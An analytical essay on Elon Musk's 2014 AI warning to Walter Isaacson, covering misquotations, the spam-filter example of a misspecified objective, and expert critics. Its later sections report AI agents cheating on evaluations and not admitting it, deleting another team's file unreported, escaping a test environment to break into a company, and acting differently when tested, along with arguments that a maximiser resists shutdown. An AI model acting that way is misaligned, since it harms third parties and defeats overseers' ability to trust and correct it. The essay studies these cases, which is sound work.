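# Elon Musk's Warning about AI in His 2014 Interview with Walter Isaacson

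## The interview and Musk's views on AI before it

On 8 October 2014 Elon Musk, the head of the electric-car maker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, gave an interview on stage in San Francisco to the writer Walter Isaacson. He spoke briefly about artificial intelligence, saying that it was advancing faster than people realised and that a machine that could improve itself would have a very bad effect if its goal was harmful to humanity. His example was a program meant to get rid of spam email whose solution is to get rid of humans. Sixteen days later, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), he said that with AI "we are summoning the demon", which became the famous phrase. The San Francisco remarks drew less attention, though they are closer to an argument, and Musk had been moving toward these views for about two years.

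### The summit and its speakers

The interview took place at the first New Establishment Summit, which the magazine Vanity Fair ran with the Aspen Institute, a non-profit that runs conferences and policy programmes. Vanity Fair had published an annual ranking called the New Establishment since 1994, and the summit marked the ranking's twentieth anniversary. *Vanity Fair New Establishment Summit 2017* (AlphaGamma, 2017) credits the magazine's editor, Graydon Carter, with the term, which covers the overlapping worlds of technology, media, entertainment and politics.

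Isaacson interviewed Musk as a host as much as a journalist. He ran the Aspen Institute, had edited Time, and was best known for his biography of Apple co-founder Steve Jobs. Nine years later he published a biography of Musk, which is the source of much of what is known about Musk's early worries over AI. At the time of the interview, Musk was forty-three and known for cars and rockets. He had founded SpaceX in 2002, partly because he wanted to see people live on Mars. He was not an AI researcher, but he had invested in two AI companies.

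Musk spoke with Isaacson on 8 October 2014. IBTimes UK, in *Elon Musk* (2014), put the talk on that Wednesday. The car site Jalopnik, in *Musk Isn't Into Flying Cars Because Of Things 'Falling On Your Head'*, wrote that Tesla would unveil its "D" the next day, and Tesla held that event on the 9th. Emerj, an AI research and media firm that catalogues Musk's statements on AI, dates the talk to 6 October and the posting of the video to the 8th. The first date is wrong, because the Aspen Institute's event page, *Vanity Fair's New Establishment Summit* (2014), lists the conference for 8 and 9 October.

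Isaacson also asked Musk about topics other than AI, including flying cars. Musk was unenthusiastic because he thought they would spoil the skyline, make more noise and raise the odds of something falling on your head, though he had thought of building one "just for fun". They also discussed the patent system, according to Jalopnik. Musk doubted that a Mars colony would offer an escape from catastrophe, since an apocalypse "may follow people from Earth". When Isaacson asked whether he read too much science fiction, Musk conceded that he probably did.

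Press reports contradict each other on how likely Musk thought it was that the whole event was a computer simulation. IBTimes UK quoted him as saying "There's a one in a billion chance that this is reality." *Elon Musk says your spam filter might kill you* (Geier, 2014) reported the opposite, that he gave one chance in a billion that the summit was a simulation. The first report is probably more accurate, because it is a full quotation and the second is mostly paraphrase. The discrepancy is minor, but it is a reason for some care with the reported wording of everything else he said that day.

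### Hassabis, Page and DeepMind

Accounts of Musk's worry about AI usually start with Demis Hassabis, who co-founded the London company DeepMind in 2010. DeepMind wanted to build a machine that could do anything the human brain can do. Musk and Hassabis met at a conference in 2012, and Hassabis then visited the SpaceX factory in Hawthorne, California, where they talked in the canteen.

There are two versions of what Hassabis told Musk. *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI* (Isaacson, 2023), an extract from the biography, reports that Musk said a settlement on Mars might preserve human consciousness after a world war, an asteroid strike or a collapse of civilisation. Hassabis told him to add AI to the list, because machines could become superintelligent (far more capable than any human in nearly every field) and might decide to dispose of us. Musk said nothing for almost a minute.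 In *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023), a New York Times investigation, Hassabis's reply is more pointed. He said the Mars plan would work so long as superintelligent machines did not follow the colonists and destroy humanity there as well.

The sharper line would understandably bother Musk in particular. A second planet protects humanity only if the same disaster does not strike both. An asteroid that hits Earth would not affect Mars, and a war probably would not either, but a hostile intelligence that can build rockets could reach both planets.

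Both accounts appeared eleven years after the lunch, and people tend to embellish stories over that much time. But Musk expressed the same idea publicly twice in 2014, on television in June and to Isaacson in October, long before either account appeared. This is decent evidence that Hassabis, or someone else, had suggested it to him by then.

The warning came from a man who was building the technology, and Musk responded by helping to fund it. According to Isaacson, Musk soon put $5 million into DeepMind so that he could monitor its work. Metz and colleagues add that this broke his informal rule against investing in companies he did not run.

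He also began to press the subject on Larry Page, the co-founder of Google and a friend of more than a decade, at whose house he often stayed. Page dismissed his concerns, and the two had a heated argument in front of the guests at one of Musk's birthday parties in the Napa Valley. Musk argued that without safeguards AI might replace humans or make them extinct. Page answered that this would simply be the next stage of evolution, and that machine consciousness might be just as valuable as human consciousness. He accused Musk of favouring his own species and called him a "specist" or "specieist" (the spelling varies with the source). Musk agreed that he was pro-human.

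It matters which birthday it was, because one of the possible birthdays came after the interview with Isaacson and so could not have influenced it.

| Source | Date given for the quarrel |
|---|---|
| Isaacson, biography extract, 2023 | Musk's 2013 birthday party |
| Metz and colleagues, December 2023 | Musk's 44th birthday, July 2015 |
| Musk's court complaint, February 2024 | 2013 |
| Musk's trial testimony, April 2026 | 2015 |

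Musk's own accounts support both dates for the quarrel with Page. The *Complaint* that opened his first lawsuit against OpenAI, the AI company he had co-founded, gives 2013 (Musk, 2024). *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* reports that he told a jury about a meeting with Page in 2015 (Roytburg, 2026). The complaint adds little to the case for 2013, because its account of the quarrel appears to be borrowed from Isaacson's book. It repeats Isaacson's phrases almost word for word, some of them in quotation marks.

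The New York Times reporters, however, spoke to two people who had been at the 2015 party. Their chronology is also more precise. They date the first meeting of DeepMind's ethics board, at SpaceX, to 14 August 2015, about a month after the quarrel, whereas Isaacson seems to place it before Musk saw President Obama in May 2015. On balance, the quarrel probably took place in 2015.

There is separate evidence that Musk and Google's Larry Page disagreed about AI before the interview. At the end of 2013, Musk heard that Google was planning to buy DeepMind. He and Luke Nosek, a co-founder of PayPal, tried to raise the money to stop the deal. During a party in Los Angeles, they shut themselves in a closet and spent an hour on Skype trying to talk DeepMind's Demis Hassabis out of selling. In Isaacson's account, Musk told Hassabis that the future of AI "should not be controlled by Larry", which suggests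 that he and Page had already argued about it at least once. The bid failed, and news of Google's purchase came out in January 2014.

Page's actual beliefs are harder to establish. Dawn, in *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections*, quoted Musk's 2026 testimony that Page thought the end of humanity would be fine "so long as artificial intelligence survives". Musk and Page were estranged by then, and the recollection helped Musk's case in the lawsuit. Metz and colleagues describe a milder vision, in which humans eventually merge with intelligent machines and many kinds of intelligence compete for resources.

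### What Musk said in public before October 2014

Musk's first public comments about AI were half jokes. In April 2014, in a filmed conversation for Inc. magazine, the investor Steve Jurvetson brought up the name on SpaceX's computer cluster, "Cyberdyne Systems", which is the company that creates the murderous network Skynet in the *Terminator* films. Emerj found no earlier video of Musk talking about the dangers of AI.

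On 17 June he gave an interview to the business channel CNBC, whose presenters asked about his stake in Vicarious, another AI start-up. Weiss (2014) reported his answer the next day in *Elon Musk*. Musk said he was not after a return and had invested in Vicarious, and earlier in DeepMind, because "I like to just keep an eye on what's going on". He saw a potentially dangerous outcome. He pointed to *Terminator* when asked what the danger was, and replied "I don't know" when asked what anyone could do about it. When the presenter Kelly Evans suggested escaping to Mars, he told her, "The AI will chase us there pretty quickly."

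People who already worried about AI disagreed about Musk's reference to *The Terminator*. Some commenters on *Elon Musk interested in AI safety*, a thread on LessWrong, the forum where much of the early discussion of AI risk took place, thought that anyone who brings up Skynet has missed the point. They argued that the film invites people to imagine an evil machine with a grudge, and sensible people then dismiss the whole subject. Others went back to the transcript, where Musk explained that the people in the film did not expect the outcome they got and quoted Monty Python's line, "Nobody expects the Spanish Inquisition." They took him to be talking about unintended results, which is much closer to what people on the forum feared. I think the transcript supports the second group, but Musk offered only a hunch that something might go wrong, with no account of how.

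The same thread contains a blunter objection to Musk's investments. One commenter wrote that DeepMind was doing ordinary AI research and that good intentions did not change what the money paid for. Another did not see how owning shares would help Musk monitor AI development unless the companies told investors things they told nobody else. Google's purchase of DeepMind had already ended his stake in the company. According to Metz and colleagues, he made money from the purchase but was unhappy about it.

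On 3 August, Musk used Twitter to recommend *Superintelligence*, a book by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom about what might happen if machines surpassed human intelligence. "We need to be super careful with AI," he wrote. "Potentially more dangerous than nukes." In a second tweet he wrote "Hope we're not just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence", and added that this was increasingly probable. A boot loader is the small program that starts a computer and loads the main system, after which it is no longer needed. The Christian Science Monitor's *Will the machines take over* noted that he also recommended James Barrat's *Our Final Invention*, which argues that such an intelligence could threaten human existence.

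Musk joined the advisory board of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge that year. CSER's *Elon Musk warns of existential risk from AI*, written in late October, says he had joined several months before. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent ruin of humanity's future. A war that killed millions but left the survivors able to rebuild would not be an existential catastrophe.

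Musk used two more terms from this literature in his interview with Isaacson. One is *recursive self-improvement*, in which an AI system improves its own design and the improved system then improves it further. In *Elon Musk Says Robots Could Be More Dangerous Than Nukes*, written for readers puzzled by the tweets, Pasick summarised theorists who expected such a system to pass human intelligence quickly.

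A *utility function* is a rule that scores outcomes, and a system that maximises it picks the action with the highest expected score. For example, a delivery robot might get ten points for delivering a parcel and lose one point for every minute it takes. The path around the garden takes five minutes and always works, so it scores 5. Climbing the wall takes two minutes, but the robot drops the parcel half the time, so the expected score is half of ten, minus two, which is 3. The robot therefore takes the path. If it could also cross the flowerbeds in three minutes without fail, that route would score 7, and the robot would trample the flowers because its score doesn't include damage to them.

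Musk's vocabulary changed between the CNBC interview in June and the October interview. In June he referred to a film and said "I don't know". Four months later he described how AI could cause harm, in the terms that Bostrom and his colleagues used. Bostrom's book is the obvious explanation, but it cannot be the whole one, because Hassabis had been talking to Musk about superintelligent machines since 2012.

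Musk's email example also had a precedent. Pasick's article quoted Stuart Armstrong, a colleague of Bostrom's at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, on a program that filters viruses out of incoming mail. Armstrong suggested that a superintelligent version would notice that killing everyone and shutting down every computer would stop all emails, and therefore all viruses. He called this "sort of a silly example". It is unknown whether Musk had read the article, but the spam filter he described to Isaacson two months later works in the same way.

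## What Musk said about AI on stage

Musk spoke about AI for only a few exchanges. The wording below comes from press reports and Emerj's partial transcription, not from the video of the talk that Vanity Fair put online. The reports differ, sometimes in ways that change the meaning.

### The claim about speed

The Daily Caller (2014), an American news site, has the fullest version of Musk's opening. "I don't think most people understand just how quickly machine intelligence is advancing," he told Isaacson. He said progress was "much faster than almost anyone realizes even within Silicon Valley", and certainly outside it, and added, "People really have no idea." Scripps News' *Musk's Mysterious 'D' Is Definitely Not A Flying Car*, which quotes him from Vanity Fair's video, has an identical first sentence, and Emerj's version is very close.

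Three other reports, from Fortune (Geier), IBTimes UK and Business Insider (*Robots Could Delete Humans Like Spam*, 2014), instead quote Musk as saying "I don't think anyone realizes how quickly artificial intelligence is advancing." This looks like a splice of his first two sentences. All three also have the same editorial insertion, "[the machine is]", at the same point, so they almost certainly copied a common text, and together they are about as much evidence as a single report.

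The splice makes Musk's claim stronger than it was. "Most people" and "almost anyone" allow for a few who did understand the pace, and Musk knew at least one of them, Hassabis, whose company was setting it. The splice also omits the mention of Silicon Valley, which was the bolder part of the remark. Musk was telling technology and media leaders at a San Francisco conference that the local industry had misjudged its own progress.

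Still, this claim was more about what people believed than about AI. Someone who expected human-level machines in 2100 would have underestimated the speed even if the right answer was 2070. Musk may have learned something through his stakes in DeepMind and Vicarious that outsiders had missed, but none of the reports mentions him citing a system, a result or a rate of progress as evidence.

### Isaacson's question

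In Emerj's transcription, Isaacson then asked, "Why is that dangerous?" Shortlist's *Real life Tony Stark fears AI could 'delete' humans* paraphrases the question. In both, Musk starts a new sentence in reply. Pieced together from the various versions, his answer was roughly that if there is a superintelligence, particularly one engaged in recursive self-improvement, and its "optimization or utility function" is detrimental to humanity, "then it will have a very bad effect".

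Geier, Business Insider and IBTimes UK left out the question and joined the two answers. The Daily Caller did the same, with an ellipsis between them.

| Source | Who underestimates the speed | Isaacson's question | What the machine does in the spam example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geier | "anyone" | Missing | "decides" (paraphrase) |
| Business Insider | "anyone" | Missing | "determines" |
| IBTimes UK | "anyone" | Missing | "determines" |
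| The Daily Caller | "most people" | Missing, with an ellipsis | "concludes" |
| Scripps News | "most people" | Missing, with an ellipsis | "concludes" |
| Shortlist | "most people" | Present, in paraphrase | "determines" |
| Emerj | "most people" | Present | No verb |

Running Musk's two answers together changes what "particularly" modifies. In the merged version, it applies to the speed of progress, and Musk appears to think that AI is advancing quickly, especially if the machine is improving itself. When Isaacson's question stands between the answers, "particularly" applies to the danger, meaning that a superintelligence with a harmful goal would be bad and one that could also redesign itself would be worse.

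The version with the question is almost certainly right. Emerj's writer got the date of the talk wrong, but he was collecting Musk's actual statements because so many articles were reporting other articles, and he is unlikely to have invented a question. The grammar also supports this version. Musk's sentence ends with "then it will have a very bad effect", which needs an "if" at the start, and the reply to Isaacson has one. IBTimes UK puts a full stop in the middle of the condition, so Musk seems to be saying that the machine's utility function is harmful to humanity, as though he were describing something that already existed.

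Musk seems to have made two separate claims, that AI was progressing quickly and that a future superintelligence would be dangerous if it could improve itself. No AI system in 2014 was redesigning itself, but that would be a fair objection only if the two claims were joined into a description of the field at the time. A listener could reject either claim and keep the other. For example, someone who thought progress was slow could still believe the danger would come later.

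The reporters' mistake was natural, because self-improvement has a lot to do with speed. Emerj itself connects the remark with the "AI foom" debate, in which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued over whether a machine that improves itself would advance very suddenly. But that debate concerns how fast a future machine would improve, not the pace of research in 2014.

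### The spam example and the headlines

Musk then gave an example of a harmful utility function. In the Daily Caller's version, he said it could be "just something like getting rid of spam email", with the machine concluding that "the best way to get rid of spam is to get rid of humans".

Musk's spam example shows how a goal could be "detrimental to humanity" without anyone intending harm, since getting rid of spam is a chore that nearly everyone would gladly hand over. The problem is a *misspecified objective*, a goal that, as written, leaves out something its designers care about. Suppose a machine is scored only on how few spam messages reach an inbox. If people send a billion a day, a filter that stops 999 out of every 1,000 still lets through a million. If there are no people, nobody sends any spam, so the machine gets a perfect score, with no penalty for killing anyone. Whether a real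 system would ever act this way is a separate question.

Armstrong's very similar example predates Pasick's August article. The Next Web (2014) quoted him in March, seven months before the summit, using it to illustrate his argument that machines could become very intelligent and therefore very powerful, and that it is extremely hard to design a motivation for such a machine that leads to a safe outcome. Musk made the same two points in the same order in his reply to Isaacson. The one difference is that Musk's machine only has to remove the people and can leave the computers running.

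IBTimes UK reports that the audience laughed at Musk's line about spam, and the Daily Caller reports that Isaacson chuckled too. Shortlist calls the laughter nervous, but it credits Vanity Fair for the story, so its writer may well not have been in the room. The line is built like a joke, with a trivial task and an excessive solution. The excess is also the serious point, because a machine that measures success only by the amount of spam would have no reason to reject that solution.

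IBTimes UK and Business Insider both ran headlines saying that AI, or robots, could "delete humans like spam". Shortlist put "delete" in quotation marks, but none of the reports quotes Musk using that word in his remarks about AI. None quotes him mentioning robots there either.

In Musk's example, the spam is email, and the machine removes people because they send it. It doesn't need to have any opinion of them. The headline's phrase "like spam" implies that the people themselves are the junk. A reader who saw only the headline would picture a machine that judges humanity worthless and gets rid of it, and would reasonably ask why a machine should feel such contempt. Commenters on LessWrong had feared the same confusion in June, when Musk brought up *The Terminator*.

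The Daily Caller repeated the confusion in the text of its article. It wrote that Musk "likened human extinction by AI to deleting spam" and described a machine that might wipe out humanity because junk email was holding back its "maximum efficiency". Musk never mentioned that motive. He said self-improvement would make a superintelligence more dangerous, but the purpose of the machine in his example was to get rid of spam.

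Geier explained the example better, writing that the program would go after people as the source of spam. But his headline was "Elon Musk says your spam filter might kill you", and he suggested that the threat could be as simple as the program readers already used. The joined quotation may explain this, because it doesn't mention superintelligence, only a "machine" in an editor's brackets, so readers can't tell Musk's hypothetical system from the filter in an ordinary email account. An ordinary filter sorts messages into folders and can't hurt anyone, whereas Musk was talking about a machine with enormous ability and a trivial goal.

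The wording changed further in translation. Gènéthique, a French bioethics site, credited the technology site Numerama for an English text that reads like a translation back from French. In it, the danger arises if the role given to the machine "is carried out to the detriment of humanity", and the effect will be "disastrous" rather than the milder "very bad". "Utility function" has become a role, presumably because a "function" can also be a job, and the technical idea is lost.

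### Science fiction and Mars

According to IBTimes UK, Isaacson asked Musk, "Do you think you maybe read too much science fiction?" Musk replied, "Yes, that's possible. Probably."

The question was fair, because someone who reads a great deal of science fiction may come to think its plots are more likely than they are, and Musk had offered no other evidence for his sense of urgency. But he conceded only a point about his reading habits and withdrew nothing, and whether his sentence about utility functions is right doesn't depend on what he reads. In June he had cited *The Terminator* himself, but none of the quotations from the October AI passage mentions a film. Reporters supplied the screen references. Geier opened his article with HAL 9000, Skynet and *The Matrix*, and IBTimes UK added the Cylons from *Battlestar Galactica*.

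Isaacson's question about Mars concerned the purpose of SpaceX. Business Insider paraphrases him as asking whether people could use the company's ships to escape "killer robots". Musk answered no, saying it was "more likely than not" that in some apocalypse scenario the disaster "may follow people from Earth". Hassabis had made much the same point to him two years earlier.

The answer is oddly hedged, with "more likely than not" and "may" in the same sentence, and it is weaker than what he had told CNBC in June, when he said AI would chase people to Mars "pretty quickly". It is also too broad if read literally, because an asteroid strike is an apocalypse scenario that would not follow people to Mars. He was presumably thinking of AI, since Isaacson had just asked about it, but the quoted words do not limit the answer to AI.

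The remark lost its hedges as news outlets repeated it. In Geier's paraphrase, the catastrophe "would likely follow us into space". Scripps News, relying on Geier's article, wrote that it "would simply follow us". IBTimes UK introduced the answer with a reference to an "inevitable AI revolution", although every version of Musk's warning begins with "if".

### The simulation remark

The longest account of the simulation remark, Langley's *Virtual reality is giving Elon Musk an existential crisis*, makes clear that Musk was giving the odds that we live in base reality rather than a simulation. Langley reports that he was answering a question about virtual reality and the future of transport. Musk had heard that the Oculus Rift, a virtual-reality headset, was so convincing that reality felt unreal afterwards. He reasoned that, with continued improvement, simulations would become indistinguishable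 from reality and there would probably be millions or billions of them. "So then what are the odds that we're actually in base reality?" he asked. "Isn't it one in billions?"

Base reality is the world that nobody is simulating. If there is one such world and a billion simulations that feel exactly like it, and people inside cannot tell which they are in, the chance that they are in base reality is about one in a billion. Langley quotes Musk's conclusion as "This feels real, but it seems unlikely to be real."

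Geier mistakenly reported that Musk gave a one-in-a-billion chance that the summit was a simulation. That would make Musk almost certain that it was real, which would be an unremarkable claim. IBTimes UK correctly gave those odds to the summit being real, and Digital Trends repeated the same quotation two years later. That quotation may be a tidied version of the question that Langley quotes, although Musk could have said both.

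He made the same argument at another conference in 2016, and press reports again differed on the odds he gave that we live in base reality. Digital Trends quoted "one in millions", while The Conversation's *Elon Musk says we're probably living in a computer simulation* has "one in billions". The Conversation also notes that Bostrom had drawn the same conclusion about simulations in 2003.

### What Musk left out

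Musk gave no probability that AI would cause a catastrophe. In the reports, the simulation odds are the only number he gives for anything so speculative. An estimate of the risk from AI would need at least three parts: the chance that anyone builds a superintelligence, the chance that its utility function is harmful, and the chance of a very bad effect if both happen. By saying "will", Musk treated the last of these as close to certain, but he gave no estimate for the other two, and the overall risk could be large or tiny depending on them. He used "more likely than not" only about whether a disaster would reach Mars once it had happened.

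In the reports, Musk doesn't propose a remedy either, whether a law, a research programme or a better way of writing utility functions, and Isaacson doesn't ask for one. When CNBC's presenters had asked him in June, he said "I don't know". Speaking at MIT sixteen days after the summit, he called for regulatory oversight.

Musk also did not give a date. His phrase "faster than almost anyone realizes" is hard to prove wrong because it does not specify a year. He was much more specific in a later written comment, quoted in the LessWrong post *Musk on AGI Timeframes*, where he put the risk of "something seriously dangerous happening" within five years, or ten at most. The post's writer had not seen him give a timeframe before, and thought this one was rather soon compared with most.

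## Whether the spam argument holds

Musk gave Isaacson a conclusion and an example, and left out most of the reasoning between them. Written out, the argument has five premises.

1. Machines may come to far exceed people in nearly every field.
2. Machines that improve their own design may get there quickly.
3. A system pursues the objective it has, which may not be the one its designers meant.
4. For some harmless-sounding objectives, the most effective course is to harm people.
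5. People may fail to stop it.

The conclusion is that a machine with an innocent task could do catastrophic harm. The argument could survive without the premise about speed, because a slow approach to superintelligence might lead to the same harm. Speed matters mainly because it leaves people less time to notice and correct a bad objective. The other four premises all have to hold, and the argument shows only that the harm is possible. Someone who gave each of the four an even chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones were true, would put the risk at one in sixteen, or about 6%.

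### The example in numbers

All the numbers here are invented. Suppose people send a billion spam messages a day, and a very capable machine can choose among three actions. It loses one point for every spam message that still arrives each day, and it picks the action with the highest score.

| Action | Spam left per day | Deaths | Score for spam alone | Score with one point off per death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
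| Install a better filter | 1,000,000 | 0 | −1,000,000 | −1,000,000 |
| Cut off the world's mail servers | 10,000 | 0 | −10,000 | −10,000 |
| Kill everyone | 0 | 8 billion | 0 | −8 billion |

If the options are ranked only by how much spam they eliminate, killing everyone comes first because it eliminates all of it, and filtering, which the designers intended, comes last. An ordinary spam filter has an equally incomplete objective, but it can only do what is in the first row. A more capable system could also do what is in the other rows. An objective that caused no trouble for years could therefore become dangerous without anyone changing it.

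The obvious fix is to penalize harm. If the machine also loses one point per death, killing everyone becomes the lowest-scoring option. But the machine would then cut off the world's mail servers, because the designers didn't include the damage to businesses and hospitals in the score. They could add that too, but they would then have to look for the next omission.

The size of the penalty also matters. Suppose the machine finds a fourth option, killing the thousand busiest spammers, which leaves 4,000 spam messages a day. It loses 4,000 points for the spam and 1,000 for the deaths, so this option scores −5,000, more than any other option. A penalty of a million points per death would rule it out, though the machine would still shut down the mail servers.

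The designers also have to define what counts as a death. If the machine counts only the deaths in official records, falsifying the records works as well as sparing people. If it counts every death from any cause, a machine built to stop spam has a reason to take over medicine. Designers can fix any of these faults once they see it, but they can't easily tell when they have found them all. They could instead restrict the machine to a short list of permitted actions, such as sorting mail into folders. That works for a spam filter, but it removes most of the reason to build a superintelligence.

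### Good, Bostrom and Omohundro

The premise about speed goes back to I. J. Good, a British mathematician who worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good imagined a machine that far surpassed the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so it could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He thought the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

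The best-known example of a harmless-sounding objective comes from Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), which describes a superintelligence whose overriding goal is to make paperclips. The machine uses first the Earth and then parts of space to make them. Emerj discusses this example right after Musk's spam remark and adds that the machine could use the atoms in human bodies.

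Bostrom's paperclip example is stronger than Musk's spam example. People cause spam, so removing them would end it. Few tasks are like that, and a critic could fairly say that designers need to take care only with those few. In Bostrom's example, people die because they are made of useful material and live on useful land, which would be true whatever the machine was making.

The American computer scientist Steve Omohundro made a general version of this argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). His example was a chess robot, which can't win games while it is switched off. A robot that planned well enough would therefore resist being switched off, and it would try to acquire more computing power to play better. Staying on and gaining computing power are *instrumental* goals, meaning they help with almost any other goal. Omohundro expected such goals to appear in any sufficiently advanced system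 unless its designers deliberately counteracted them.

This gives a reason to expect that the machine would be hard to stop. If it cuts off the mail servers and people then switch it off and restart the servers, a billion spam messages a day come back. Allowing the shutdown would therefore lower its score by almost a billion points a day.

However, Omohundro's reasoning assumes a system that actually maximises a score, over a long period and across everything it could do. A program that carries out one request and then stops has much less to gain from seizing computers or protecting itself.

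### Science fiction and narrow tools

Critics in 2014 often complained that Musk had got the idea from films. Erik Sofge, in Popular Science (2014), wrote that readers could dismiss Musk's beliefs as "sci-fi-informed paranoia" and still admire him. He described a "collective fever dream" in which people assumed that superintelligence was inevitable "despite all evidence to the contrary". Nobody had shown that it was inevitable, as Sofge said, but the argument requires only that it be possible. Nor did the argument come from films. Stanley Kubrick, for example, drew on the ideas of the theorist I. J. Good, whom he consulted while making *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

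Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, made a better version of the complaint. *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots* (Metz, 2018) describes a debate in which Brooks told the writer Sam Harris, "This is something you have made up." He implied that nobody could prove Harris's argument right or wrong. In 2014 that would have been a largely fair criticism of Musk, because no system was capable enough to test. It is less fair now, because researchers can give AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) a goal and some rules, and count how often the agents break the rules to reach the goal.

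In his November 2014 essay *Artificial Intelligence Is a Tool, Not a Threat*, Brooks argued that it was a mistake to worry about malevolent AI appearing in the next few hundred years. He thought people had mistaken rapid progress in one part of the field for progress toward a machine with intentions of its own. To be a threat, he argued, a machine would need to understand the world directly, manipulate it with hands or other tools, and understand people well enough to outwit them. On this view, a spam filter can only get better at filtering spam.

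The word "malevolent" misses Musk's point, since the machine he describes has no malice. The MIT physicist Max Tegmark explained this well in Scientific American's *Max Tegmark on the Threat of a Robot Takeover*. He asked readers to imagine running a hydroelectric project and finding an anthill in the area about to be flooded. They would probably flood it anyway, even though they didn't hate the ants.

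Brooks was right about filters, since none has grown into an agent. Companies instead built general-purpose systems and then gave them tasks. The non-profit METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, asks agents to recreate complex programs without seeing the original code. According to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026), they can complete tasks of this kind that would take people weeks. Brooks's timescale now looks far too long for the parts of his list that software can handle. His point about hands has held up better, though a machine that can send messages and pay people may not need hands.

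On 19 November 2014, six weeks after the interview, Mark Zuckerberg invited Musk to dinner with Yann LeCun, who ran Facebook's AI laboratory, and three other colleagues. They tried and failed to persuade him that he was wrong. Metz says little about their arguments, but reports Zuckerberg's later view that Musk's warnings were "pretty irresponsible" because panic at such an early stage could threaten the benefits of self-driving cars and medical AI. This objection concerns the harm overreacting could do, so Zuckerberg could be right even if all five premises were true.

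Oren Etzioni, who led the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, came closer to disputing the premises. In 2018 he said that AI systems were so limited that it made no sense to spend much time worrying about superintelligence. But specialists had been poor at judging how long such limits would last. In January 2016 DeepMind revealed a machine that could play Go at a professional level, two weeks after LeCun had called such a machine unlikely. That is evidence for Musk's remark about speed, but it is little help in judging whether a superintelligence would be dangerous.

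### Understanding a goal and having it

A machine clever enough to defeat humanity would understand that "get rid of spam" does not mean "get rid of people", and this is probably the most natural objection to Musk's example. But understanding what someone wants is different from wanting it too. A tax adviser may know exactly what Parliament meant by a tax relief and still use a loophole that Parliament never intended. The machine in the worked example could predict perfectly that its designers would be horrified, which would help it foresee their resistance but would not change the score.

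Critics reasonably object that developers of modern AI systems do more than write down a number for the system to maximise. Developers train the system on a vast amount of human writing and give it instructions in ordinary language, which it usually interprets sensibly. If training gives a system its goals as well as its knowledge, the machine in Musk's example is a poor comparison. But developers also use reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for results, and a system can learn to get the reward without doing the intended task. Metz describes an early case in which OpenAI trained a program to win points in a boat-racing game, and it did so by spinning in circles, hitting walls and ramming other boats.

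The boat program did not know what a race was, so its behaviour doesn't answer the objection. Recent tests are more informative because the systems tested can follow written rules. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, published *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, which reports cheating in all of its capability evaluations. *最新安全评估报告*, a Chinese news report on the study by 茄子 (2026), gives the details. Five models from OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had to find a hidden string of characters by hacking into a simulated system. Cheating meant going outside the task or breaking its rules, for example by looking up the answer online or attacking a system that was not the target. The rates ranged from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, which cheated in 67 of 475 runs. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested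 for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) adds that most of the models did not admit to cheating when asked.

The institute cautions that none of this proves a human-like intention to deceive. It is still good evidence that a system can be given clear rules and pursue the result in ways they don't allow.

Newer results are more encouraging for the critics. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security start-up Gray Swan launched in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks across 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, compared with 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives 62.8% for another Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash. The wide gap between models suggests that cheating depends heavily on how a developer trains a model, and not simply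 on how capable the model is.

One of Gray Swan's cases closely resembles Musk's. Faisal reports that an agent was assigned to free up space in a storage area that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion. Deleting the file did free up space, just as removing people would reduce spam. The harm was trivial, but the agent met its stated goal by deleting something that any colleague would have known to protect.

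More serious cases have occurred. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that in July OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the AI company Hugging Face to look for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation. In a separate test by the UK institute, Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network. The testers had switched on internet access, and the model was running without its usual cybersecurity safeguards. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), in nine of the 43 runs the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations.

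Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes such incidents to poor security and also to a "willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task". That willingness is very close to what Musk was describing, though on a vastly smaller scale.

Some evidence suggests that serious cases are rare. For *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic searched about 481 million records of its models' activity. It found the four break-ins it already knew about and, apart from the UK institute's case, nothing else as bad. This is weaker evidence than the total suggests, because most of the records showed no sign that the model had reached the internet. Only 9.2 million passed the first filter, and Claude itself did the second review.

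The argument depends on whether training gives a system the goal its developers meant or only a habit of scoring well. A model that cheats on a small task may be harmless on a large one, where the wrongdoing is more obvious. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) takes the opposite view, and one experiment supports it. InternetUA reports that Anthropic researchers found in August that models that learned to cheat in training went on to misbehave in more serious ways.

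To settle the matter, researchers would need to know how often models cheat in everyday use, when they have no hint that anyone is testing them, and whether they cheat less as they become more capable. Test scores alone aren't enough, because a model may behave better when it recognises a test. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that the company's models may do this more often than Anthropic believes.

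### How fast machines could improve themselves

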